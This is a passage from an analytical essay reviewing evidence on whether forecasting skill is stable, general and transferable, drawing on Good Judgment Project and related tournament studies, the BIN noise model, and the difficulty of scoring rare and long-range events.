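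Forecasters chose which questions to answer. Standardising scores removes the advantage of picking easy questions, but not the advantage of picking ones they know more about than other forecasters do. The project's rule for skipped questions encouraged this, since answering helped a forecaster only if they could beat the group's average. Some of the measured skill may therefore be skill at recognising what one knows, and someone facing a one-shot decision usually can't choose a more familiar one instead. Still, forecasters do not seem to have been very selective. They attempted 61% of the questions on average, and the number they attempted had almost no relation to their accuracy.

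The forecasters were also an unusual group. Everyone who joined had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. On three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, they averaged 2.10 correct, compared with 2.18 for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analysis included only people who had taken part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions. Fewer than half of the 1,593 people who began the first season met that standard, and some of the others may have left because they were doing badly.

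All this makes it risky to generalize to people in general, but it does not explain why those who stayed kept roughly the same ranking. If anything, lasting differences are harder to detect among people of similar ability, because luck accounts for more of the gaps between them. The main analysis also excluded the top 2% from the first season, whom the project had moved into special teams, but including them did not change the results.

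Part of the consistency came from the project's own experiments. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and with or without training, and many kept the same assignment for both seasons. Being in a good team would therefore have helped someone in both years. But training and teamwork together accounted for only about 12% of the variance in accuracy, so most of the lasting differences must have other causes.

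### One skill or several

Scores could be consistent even if forecasting were several separate skills. Suppose some people are good at judging elections and others at judging oil prices. With enough questions of each type, both groups would do reliably well on part of the tournament, and the overall ranking would look fairly stable. But such a record would be of little use to someone facing a new type of question.

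To look for separate skills, Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region, answer format and how long they stayed open. They gave each forecaster a separate score for each category, such as Latin America, China or the eurozone, and calculated how strongly these scores correlated. The correlations were positive for all three ways of sorting, so people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others.

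The researchers then applied factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of hidden quantities that could produce a given set of correlations. In each of the three analyses, a single factor captured what they call "a large proportion of the variance", though they give no percentage. If judging China and judging Latin America were unrelated skills, the analysis would have needed a separate factor for each. The single factor is the most direct sign in the tournament records that forecasters differ in a general skill.

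Tetlock's earlier tournaments support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that in his study of experts, calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. The corresponding correlation for discrimination was 0.31. Experts who judged their own field well were somewhat better than their peers at judging other fields, but there were many exceptions.

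A general factor could be a way of reasoning, but it could also be anything else that helps on every question, most obviously effort. In the project's data, the best single predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.23 for a test of abstract reasoning, and 0.18 and 0.20 for two quizzes on world affairs. The tournament scored forecasts for every day they stood. Someone who read the news and revised therefore had better information for much of the time a question was open than someone who answered once, and a leaderboard does not separate this diligence from skill.

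The researchers partly separated the two by repeating their analysis with only each person's first forecast on each question. The advantage of frequent updaters necessarily disappeared, but accuracy was still clearly related to intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork. So some people were better from the start. First forecasts are also closer to one-shot decisions, which people can research as much as they like beforehand but can't revise afterwards. A stricter test of premise 1 would measure how consistent people's scores are using first forecasts alone.

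Another explanation for the general factor is that many of the questions only seemed to be about unique events. One asked whether the price of Brent crude oil for November 2011 would exceed $115 by a certain date. Mellers and colleagues point out that a numerate forecaster would see that the answer depended partly on how close the price already was to $115 and how often it moved that far in the time available. Oil prices had moved by a few dollars many times before. The many questions about leaders keeping or losing office also invited comparison with past cases.

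Good forecasters seem to rely on such comparisons. The project asked trained forecasters to record which parts of their training they used for each prediction. According to AI Impacts, predictions they marked "comparison classes" had an average Brier score of 0.17, and the next-best category averaged 0.26. Some of that difference may have arisen because people looked for comparisons when good ones were easy to find, and those questions were probably easier anyway. But in two datasets that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who mentioned comparison classes more often in their written explanations were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32, while those who wrote more about the future were less accurate.

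The general factor may therefore be largely an ability to find relevant precedents and adjust for the case at hand. That ability would work equally well on China and Latin America, and on two-week and one-year questions, so it would produce a single factor. It is a real skill, and it applies to events that happen only once. But the tournament had few events without precedents, so the factor analysis can't show that the skill works on them.

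### Superforecasters from one year to the next

At the end of each season, the project named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them together in elite teams for the next season. Most qualified through their Brier scores, but some came from prediction markets that the project ran in parallel. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so success is measured by profit.

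People often cite two figures as proof that superforecasters are not just lucky. Accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70% of first-year superforecasters kept their status in the second year. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives both figures, and AI Impacts traces them to page 104 of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. AI Impacts also explains that the correlation covers all the forecasters, not just the best.

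Other calculations from the same project show a weaker year-to-year correlation in forecasters' performance. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' leaderboard ranks correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons, and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the prediction markets, where a single large bet could decide someone's earnings for the year, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18.

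Some of the gap between these figures and 0.65 comes from how the leaderboard handled skipped questions. It filled in the group average for each one, which pulled strong forecasters who answered few questions towards the middle. The figures also probably leave out the top 2%, most of whom had moved to elite teams, and a correlation usually falls when the extremes are missing.

But part of the drop may be real. When researchers randomly split the questions that 515 forecasters had answered over four seasons, accuracy on one half had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on the other. Each half contained only about 21 questions per person, far fewer than a full season offered, so if only skill mattered, accuracy in two whole seasons should correlate at least as strongly. But random halves come from the same months, so they share conditions that separate seasons don't, such as a belief that happened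 to suit the period or a forecaster's enthusiasm at the time. AI Impacts suggests that many volunteers cut back on their effort from one year to the next because of fatigue or changes in their lives. For someone choosing a judge on last year's record, 0.4 is a more cautious estimate than 0.75.

A different problem is that the 70% figure seems too high. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year should be in the top 2% the next. Either the project judged existing superforecasters by a looser standard, or something other than their own skill helped them stay at the top.

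The best-known result about superforecasters has the same problem. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) reports that they did not regress toward the mean in either of the two years after they were selected. Mellers and colleagues present this as evidence of skill in their 2019 chapter. It does rule out pure luck, but even skilled top scorers should fall back a little on new questions. If the superforecasters did not, something must have raised their performance in the meantime.

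The elite teams are the likely reason. Their members worked with other proven forecasters, and Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that they were more likely than others to share relevant news and put questions to teammates. Being named superforecasters may also have motivated them. The 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Because the project moved all of them into elite teams, their later scores can't separate the skill they already had from what the project added. A cleaner test would have moved only a random half of them.

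Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, compared elite forecasters with ordinary crowds three times as large, both in team contests and in prediction markets, where people traded individually. The elite's combined forecasts were more accurate in both settings, so teamwork can't be the whole explanation for their advantage. Forecasters who had reached the elite by trading also did as well as the rest of the elite when they later had to state probabilities, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. This suggests that profit and Brier scores measure much the same ability.

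The longest record comes from Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' predictions. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 of them with 14,179 members of the public on 108 questions over six years. On forecasts matched by question and day, the superforecasters' average score was 0.166 and the public's was 0.259, on the 0-to-2 scale. The superforecasters were better at both calibration and discrimination. About 95% of the time, a superforecaster would give a higher probability to an outcome that happened than to one that did not, compared with about 87% for a member of the public.

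This shows that the group kept its lead long after the original tournament, but it doesn't show that individual members kept theirs, because the company added new forecasters. The comparison again mixes skill with effort, since superforecasters made almost 11 forecasts per question and the public made 2.8. Comparing forecasts from the same day ensures that the same news was available to both groups, but it doesn't ensure that both read it.

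A fairer comparison is with people who follow world affairs for a living. Slate Star Codex and Karvetski both repeat the claim that the project's best forecasters were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters* traces the claim to an unpublished study. That study found a 35% difference, but it combined the forecasters' answers by a better method than it used for the analysts'. When the same kind of method was used for both groups, the forecasters' lead was 10% and not statistically significant. It is still remarkable that amateurs could match professionals without classified information, but this comparison does not show the large lead that superforecasters had over the public.

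### A second tournament with random assignment

In the 2011 tournament, forecasters could choose which research team to join, and press coverage drew volunteers to some teams. In its next contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA assigned forecasters at random to three research groups, so no group could do better by attracting better people. The groups tried to combine human judgment with statistical models. Himmelstein and colleagues belonged to one of the groups and analysed two seasons of its data.

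The first season, in 2018, used unpaid volunteers. Of the 1,939 people randomly assigned to the group, only 559 made any forecasts, and the analysis covered the 326 who made at least five. Random assignment therefore did not make these forecasters typical of the public, or even of those who signed up. For the second season, in 2019, the organisers recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to get paid, and only 11% had a bachelor's degree. The second season therefore tested whether the earlier findings depended on educated enthusiasts.

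For each season, the researchers split the questions in half by resolution date and compared forecasters' accuracy on the earlier and later halves. They also tested how well different kinds of information predicted accuracy on a final set of questions.

| | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters analysed | 326 | 547 |
| Questions in the season | 188 | 398 |
| Questions answered per person | 14 | 55 |
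| Correlation between earlier and later accuracy | 0.36–0.40 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Correlation of test scores with final accuracy | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Correlation of past accuracy with final accuracy | 0.28–0.41 | 0.48–0.55 |

The ranges come from three measures of accuracy, two of which adjust for when people made their forecasts. The adjusted measures were at least as stable as the unadjusted one, so the consistency did not come only from some people habitually forecasting late.

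Accuracy was more stable among the paid workers, but mainly because they answered more questions. Applying the reliability formula in reverse gives a single question a reliability of roughly 0.07 to 0.09 among the volunteers and 0.04 to 0.07 among the paid workers. The Good Judgment Project's reliability of 0.88 works out to about 0.06 per question, if it reflects the 121 questions its forecasters typically answered. These figures are rough because some volunteers were far more active than others, but a single answer seems to reveal similarly little about a forecaster's skill in all three groups.

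At the start of a tournament nobody has a record, so organisers can only use tests of reasoning, thinking style and knowledge to predict who will forecast well. Himmelstein and colleagues found that these tests helped at first, but once about 20 questions had resolved, forecasters' past accuracy predicted their future accuracy better. Adding the test scores to past accuracy then improved the predictions very little, if at all.

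Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts someone had made was the best predictor of their future accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved, after which their past accuracy became the better predictor. Among the paid workers, whose effort varied less, past accuracy was the best predictor as soon as it was available. If lasting differences in accuracy came only from differences in effort, they should have been smaller among the paid workers, but the correlation between earlier and later accuracy was as high as 0.66. The workers could still choose how much to read, so the comparison does not fully control for effort, but it makes effort a less likely explanation for all of the consistency.

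The questions in the new tournament had the same limits as the earlier ones. In the first season, 45% of them had ordered ranges as answers, such as ranges for the closing price of gold on 5 September 2018. Others were about who would win Mexico's presidential election, or whether the World Health Organization would declare an international health emergency by a certain date. For most of these, a forecaster could look up a price history, an opinion poll or a list of earlier declarations. Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results would generalise to other domains, though they expect past performance to be even more informative in fields that forecasters know well.

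## Experiments on training, teamwork and transfer to other judgment tasks

Leaderboards can show that some people consistently forecast better than others, but not what those people do differently or whether others could learn it. To find out, researchers have to change how people forecast and see whether accuracy changes. The Good Judgment Project built such experiments into its tournament.

### A 45-minute course and a team

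*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers randomly divided 1,593 forecasters among nine groups in the first season. The groups combined three levels of training with three ways of working. Some forecasters got no training, and the rest took one of two online courses lasting about 45 minutes. One course taught scenario thinking, such as imagining more possible futures and checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. The other taught probabilistic reasoning, which included starting from how often similar events happen, averaging estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and watching for overconfidence and other common errors.

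Forecasters also worked in one of three ways: alone, alone but able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25 who discussed the questions on a website. Team members got extra instruction in explaining their forecasts and criticising each other's, so the team results reflect that instruction as well as the teamwork.

Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. People who saw only the spread of other forecasts did better than those who worked alone, but worse than teams. In the second season, the organisers kept the most effective versions and added teams of superforecasters. The scores below are on the 0-to-2 scale and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

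| Second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The benefits of training and teamwork remained after the researchers adjusted for how early people made their first forecast and how often they revised it, so training didn't work only by making people more diligent. It improved both calibration and discrimination.

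*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the effects of the hour-long training over all four seasons. Among people working alone, trained forecasters had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained ones in successive seasons, and their lead lasted to the end of each nine-month season. The organisers revised the course every year and forecasters could reread it at any time, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last without a refresher.

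These percentages may be slightly too high. Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a season, and in the first season trained forecasters attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, so the cut-off may have removed more half-hearted forecasters from the trained groups than from the untrained ones. But Mellers and colleagues kept almost everyone in their analysis of the first two seasons and still found a clear effect of training.

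Even taken at face value, the gains from training explain only a small part of the differences between forecasters. In the first two seasons, the trained group's average standardised score was better than the untrained group's by 0.12 and 0.15, while scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.25. A typical trained forecaster therefore beat roughly 70% of untrained ones, but training accounted for only 5–8% of the variance between people. Selecting forecasters by their early scores had a larger effect. The 100 people with the best scores after 25 questions beat the worst 100 by 0.54 on later questions. If the average forecaster was halfway between the two groups, selecting the top 100 improved scores by about 0.27, around twice the gain from training.

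The table gives a similar impression. In the middle two weeks, trained teams scored 0.11 better than untrained individuals, and superforecasters, probably helped by their elite teammates, scored 0.09 better than trained teams.

People may also learn from the trials themselves. According to Mellers and colleagues, the best forecasters in the first two seasons saw forecasting as a skill that needed deliberate practice. But Chang and colleagues compared returning forecasters with newcomers and found that having taken part in an earlier season made no significant difference to accuracy. That comparison is imperfect because veterans chose to come back. Forecasters also did improve within each season. Overall, the evidence that many scored trials identify good judges is stronger than the evidence that they make people better judges.

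Whether the skill could apply to new subjects also depends on what the course taught. In the third season, the project added a module on political science, covering key players, international institutions and unlikely but important events. Forecasters recorded which principles they used, and using the general principles of probability was correlated with better accuracy, while using the political ones was not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the helpful part of the course was not specific to politics.

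### Bias, information and noise

The project's researchers designed the course mainly to remove biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a statistical model, BIN, to find out what the course actually changed. The model divides an improvement in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise.

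They introduce the idea with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25% every time. Three other forecasters each differ from this person in one way. The Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, can be calculated from the probabilities.

| Forecaster | Forecast for two heads | Expected Brier score |
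|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.1875 |
| Information: sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Bias: thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0.1996 |
| Noise: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The informed forecaster gives each answer as often as the noisy one does. Telling them apart requires comparing their answers with the outcomes over many rounds, because only the informed forecaster's answers vary with the outcome. The noisy forecaster also does worse than someone who ignores the evidence and always says 25%.

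In this game, the score has a simple breakdown:

Brier score = uncertainty + bias² + noise − information

Uncertainty is 0.1875, the score for always saying 25%. Bias is the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency. Information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, or how far they move together, and noise is the remaining variance in the forecasts. The informed and noisy forecasters' answers both have a variance of 0.0625, but it is all information for the informed forecaster, which lowers the score to 0.125, and all noise for the noisy one, which raises the score to 0.25.

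Real forecasts need a more elaborate model, because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. A forecaster with a strong bias towards zero has little room to be noisy, so the two errors get mixed up. Satopää and colleagues therefore work on a scale without limits. They give each event a hidden number Z, which sums up everything that bears on it, including developments still to come. The event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster has only an impression of Z, called X here, and the three components are:

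- bias = average of X − average of Z
- information = covariance of X and Z
- noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

Z has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0, for someone who knows nothing about the event, to 1, for someone who knows everything. Noise has no upper limit. The model then converts X into the probability that the forecaster reports, on the assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. The method would not work without this assumption, because forecasters who knew how noisy they were would make more cautious forecasts to compensate and would be indistinguishable from noise-free forecasters with less information.

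The researchers estimated these quantities for pairs of groups, such as trained and untrained forecasters. They used yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days and took the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved. They recoded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. About one question in five resolved as a change, and most groups expected more change than occurred.

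To divide the improvement among bias, information and noise, they replaced the first group's value for each with the second group's, one at a time, and recorded how much the expected Brier score fell at each step. The amounts depend on the order, since extra information lowers the score little when a forecaster's judgments are very noisy. So they averaged over all six possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. The first three columns below give the reduction in the comparison group's Brier score due to each component.

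| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
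| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

A course meant to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect it helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently, for instance by making clear that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means only 9 to 1.

Reduced bias accounts for only about a tenth of the gain from training, which also helps answer sceptics who attribute good records to beliefs that happened to suit the period. If trained forecasters had gained simply by betting on the status quo in quiet years, the gain would appear in the model as reduced bias. Satopää and colleagues argue more generally that if probabilities for unique events meant nothing, no course could have made hundreds of them systematically more accurate.

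In this model, "noise" is what remains after accounting for bias and information, so it may include systematic errors that the model leaves out. Satopää and colleagues tested the model with simulated data and with a laboratory game in which they varied how much information forecasters saw and how distorted it was. The model detected those changes. But it assigns a single bias to a whole group. If one member is always too optimistic and another always too pessimistic, their errors count as noise even though both people are consistent. Selecting superforecasters could therefore reduce measured noise just by removing people with consistent individual biases.

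Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe more to suppressing random error than to unusually sharp readings of the news: "Discipline may matter more than creativity here." That is a fair conclusion, since noise reduction was the largest source of the superforecasters' advantage, but half of the advantage came from other sources. Superforecasters' estimated information was 0.60, compared with 0.32 for untrained individuals. That is a big difference, although it improved the Brier score less than the fall in noise from 1.02 to 0.28 did.

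To the extent that the skill is consistency, it should transfer to other judgment tasks. Someone who ignores irrelevant details and gives similar evidence similar weight will make fewer random errors about epidemics as well as elections. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simply averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, so an organisation facing a one-shot decision could get much of the same benefit by asking several people and averaging their answers.

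But removing noise from a forecaster's judgments doesn't give them more information about the case. In the coin game, a forecaster with no noise and no information says 25% in every round and cannot tell which rounds will end in two heads. Someone who judges an unprecedented event with little noise may likewise avoid wild errors but still have little idea what will happen.

One question from the first season shows the limits of relying on past frequencies. On 1 September 2011, the organisers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained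 individuals. These scores are equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The 15% may have been reasonable, but the training did not help anyone foresee the stabbing.

Competition may have made the best forecasters worse at anticipating late surprises. About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters were more biased than trained teams because they gave change too low a probability. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to finish first. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting gives the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of winning. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% improves their score by about 0.0025 if it does not happen and worsens it by about 0.0875 if it does. They lose on average, but 95% of the time they gain a little on rivals who report honestly.

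### Do good forecasters judge other things well?

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested transfer more directly by giving superforecasters laboratory tasks that were not forecasts. Forecasting tests whether judgments agree with the facts, which they call correspondence. The laboratory tasks covered three other standards. In the paper's terms, coherence means following the rules of logic as well as those of probability, consistency means judging similar cases alike, and discrimination means judging different cases differently, whether or not the judgments are right.

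Consistency and discrimination are useful where nobody can check the answer, as with many diagnoses and prison sentences. Mellers and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 27 family doctors estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points in 38% of the repeats, and by more than 20 points in 13%. Doctors this inconsistent must be wrong some of the time, even if nobody learns which patients had heart failure.

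The researchers compared superforecasters with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The superforecasters beat or tied with the other groups on the tests of consistency, discrimination and coherence. In a seminar quoted by AI Impacts, Barbara Mellers discussed the kind of problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used to expose errors of reasoning. She said that some superforecasters still made the usual errors, but less often than other people, and that they made more use of base rates alongside the details of the case.

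The ties are harder to interpret than the wins. A task may be so easy that undergraduates do nearly as well as anyone can, or a test may be too small to detect a real advantage for superforecasters. In either case, a tie is weak evidence about transfer. But a tie could also mean that the task depends on an ability that forecasting tournaments do not select for, so that someone chosen for their forecasting record would do no better on it than an undergraduate. It is mildly encouraging that the superforecasters never did worse than the undergraduates, since they should sometimes have done worse if the abilities were unrelated.

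Earlier research had mostly found weak links between coherence and accuracy, but some studies found that giving more weight to coherent people made combined forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. That improvement supports premise 2 because it suggests that people who reason well on one kind of task tend to do well on another.

The superforecasters' laboratory results do not show that practice at forecasting improves other judgments. The superforecasters may already have been able reasoners who would have done just as well in the laboratory without entering a tournament. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a season of forecasting and test them on other tasks afterwards.

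None of these experiments bears directly on premise 3, because participants only had to make judgments, not carry out decisions in the world.

### Finding good forecasters with a short test

If the same people are good at many kinds of judgment, tests of other judgments should identify good forecasters without a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, has tried this. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people about 103 minutes of tests, including number puzzles, pattern puzzles and problems in updating a probability. Overall test scores correlated at about 0.7 with forecasting accuracy, and scores on a 17-minute selection of the tests correlated at 0.61. In a second study, with 1,194 people, the correlation was about 0.67.

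Some of the most useful tests took only two or three minutes. One, which required no knowledge of world affairs, measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1.

A correlation of 0.7 is far higher than the 0.22 that Himmelstein and colleagues found between test scores and accuracy among their tournament volunteers. The task probably explains much of the difference. Merkle and colleagues asked only about quantities with a recorded history, and participants had to give a range of likely future values. Some of the tests also involved continuing a series, so they overlapped with the forecasting task. The researchers chose these forecasting questions partly because they could reuse them with new dates, which is impossible with a unique event.

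A team led by Mark Himmelstein has developed a one-hour version that also includes real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that it explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. A post of the same name in the newsletter Telling the Future discussed an earlier version that explained just over 60% of the variance, or about 40% using the cognitive tasks alone. Much of the test's power therefore comes from real forecasts, which the organisers still have to wait a month or more to score.

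These tests identify poor forecasters better than they identify the very best. Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests gave more information about people of below-average ability. On the one-hour test, a third of known superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile, while the top 20% of test takers made forecasts about as accurate as those of superforecasters. Such a test could help rule out weak candidates for judging a single decisive case, but choosing among the strong ones would still require a long track record.

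## How accuracy changes on distant, rare and unprecedented events

The long track records that identify the best forecasters come almost entirely from questions about the next few months whose answers could plausibly have gone either way. Premise 2 requires the same skill to work on events that are decades away, very improbable or unlike anything in the record. Each of these three differences causes a different problem.

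### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

People call an event unprecedented in three senses. The exact event may never have happened before, although many similar ones have. There may be no useful comparison class, because nothing similar has happened or because the similar cases differ in ways that matter. Or there may be plenty of past cases, but they have become a poor guide because the world now works differently.

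Most tournament questions are about events that have never happened in exactly the same form but resemble past ones. Assad's situation in the winter of 2011 was new, but many other rulers had faced uprisings. Even the COVID-19 pandemic had precedents in this sense. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, call it a "grayish" swan rather than a black one, because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier.

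A treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, would have no close precedent. Arms control treaties offer some comparison, but none of them limited a commercial technology in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI forecasting systems gave such a treaty a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question fell outside the range in which these systems are probably accurate, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts challenged his views. Without scored forecasts on comparable treaties, nobody can tell whether he has found a real limit or is excusing an unwelcome answer. The agreement between the two systems adds little evidence,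 because companies usually build such forecasters on the same few general-purpose models.

AI progress is an example of the remaining sense. Forecasters have years of test scores to work from, but they have to judge whether scores are still improving at the same pace.

Learning theory's guarantees cover only new tasks from the same environment as the old ones. They don't apply when an event has no comparable past cases or when the world has changed, so experiments are needed to find out how far forecasting skill carries over to those situations.

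### Forecasts ten and twenty-five years ahead

Long-range forecasts are hard to study because many old ones are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy points out, and others depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more. Philip Tetlock has one of the few usable sets. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the set in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

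They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One gives every case a 0% chance of change. The other gives every case a probability equal to the share of cases that changed over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The Brier scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| | No change | Actual base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
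| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation only matched the simple rules on 5-year forecasts but easily beat them on 10-year and 25-year forecasts. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

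Experts on secession and border disputes were no better than non-experts at forecasting in their own field. Errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast with the time horizon as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a country that wants a bomb has to meet well-understood engineering requirements, whereas political science has no comparable account of what makes a border move. If they are right, knowing how something works can keep forecasts accurate over decades better than general good judgment can. Still, non-experts on borders beat both rules, one of which had the benefit of hindsight.

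However, the evidence is thin. All ten "yes" outcomes in the nuclear data come from India, Pakistan or North Korea. Three countries produced ten outcomes because the researchers asked about some of them in both years and scored each at several horizons. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm.

In 1997 Tetlock had also asked whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the proliferation experts put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters put it at 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score over the two periods would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the best forecasters can lose their standing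 because of a single nuclear war at the wrong moment.

One can at least check whether such forecasts are consistent with each other. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 5% risk per decade implies 12% over 25 years, 23% over 50 and 40% over 100. The experts' average answers were 11%, 29% and 40%. The others' 13% for the first decade implies 29%, 50% and 75%, but they answered 18%, 30% and 42%. Unless they expected the danger to fade, they underestimated how quickly a steady risk adds up. The comparison is rough because it uses group averages, but it suggests that consistency is one part of good judgment that could persist when an event has no comparison class. It does not show that the experts were right, because someone who started from 0.5% per decade could have been just as consistent.

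### How many questions it takes to score rare events

If a nuclear war does not happen, that single outcome is not enough to tell whether 5% or 13% was the better forecast. Scoring forecasts on more events of the same kind would help, but the number needed is very large when the events are rare.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to every event on a long list and another gives each of them 3%. Choosing between them could change a decision. Someone who can pay $2 to avoid a $100 loss should pay if the risk is 3% but not if it is 1%.

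Suppose one forecaster gives each of many rare events a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, they score 0.0001 and 0.0009 when an event doesn't happen, so the first forecaster gains 0.0008 on the second. When an event does happen, they score 0.9801 and 0.9409, so the first forecaster loses 0.0392, which cancels the lead from 49 non-events. The second forecaster therefore comes out ahead only if more than 2% of the events happen.

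Now suppose that 3% is correct. On a single question, the forecaster who wrongly said 1% will still get the better score 97% of the time. Over 50 questions, there is a 22% chance that nothing on the list happens and the wrong forecaster wins every round. Over n independent questions, the expected number of events is 0.03n, with a standard deviation of √(0.03 × 0.97 × n). To cut the wrong forecaster's chance of leading to about 5%, the expected number has to exceed the break-even point of 0.02n by 1.645 standard deviations:

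0.01n = 1.645 × √(0.0291n), which gives n ≈ 790.

It takes about 8,000 questions to separate forecasters who give rare events a 0.1% chance from those who say 0.3%, more than the whole IARPA tournament included. Fewer than 20 questions are enough to separate forecasts of 20% and 60%, which also differ by a factor of three.

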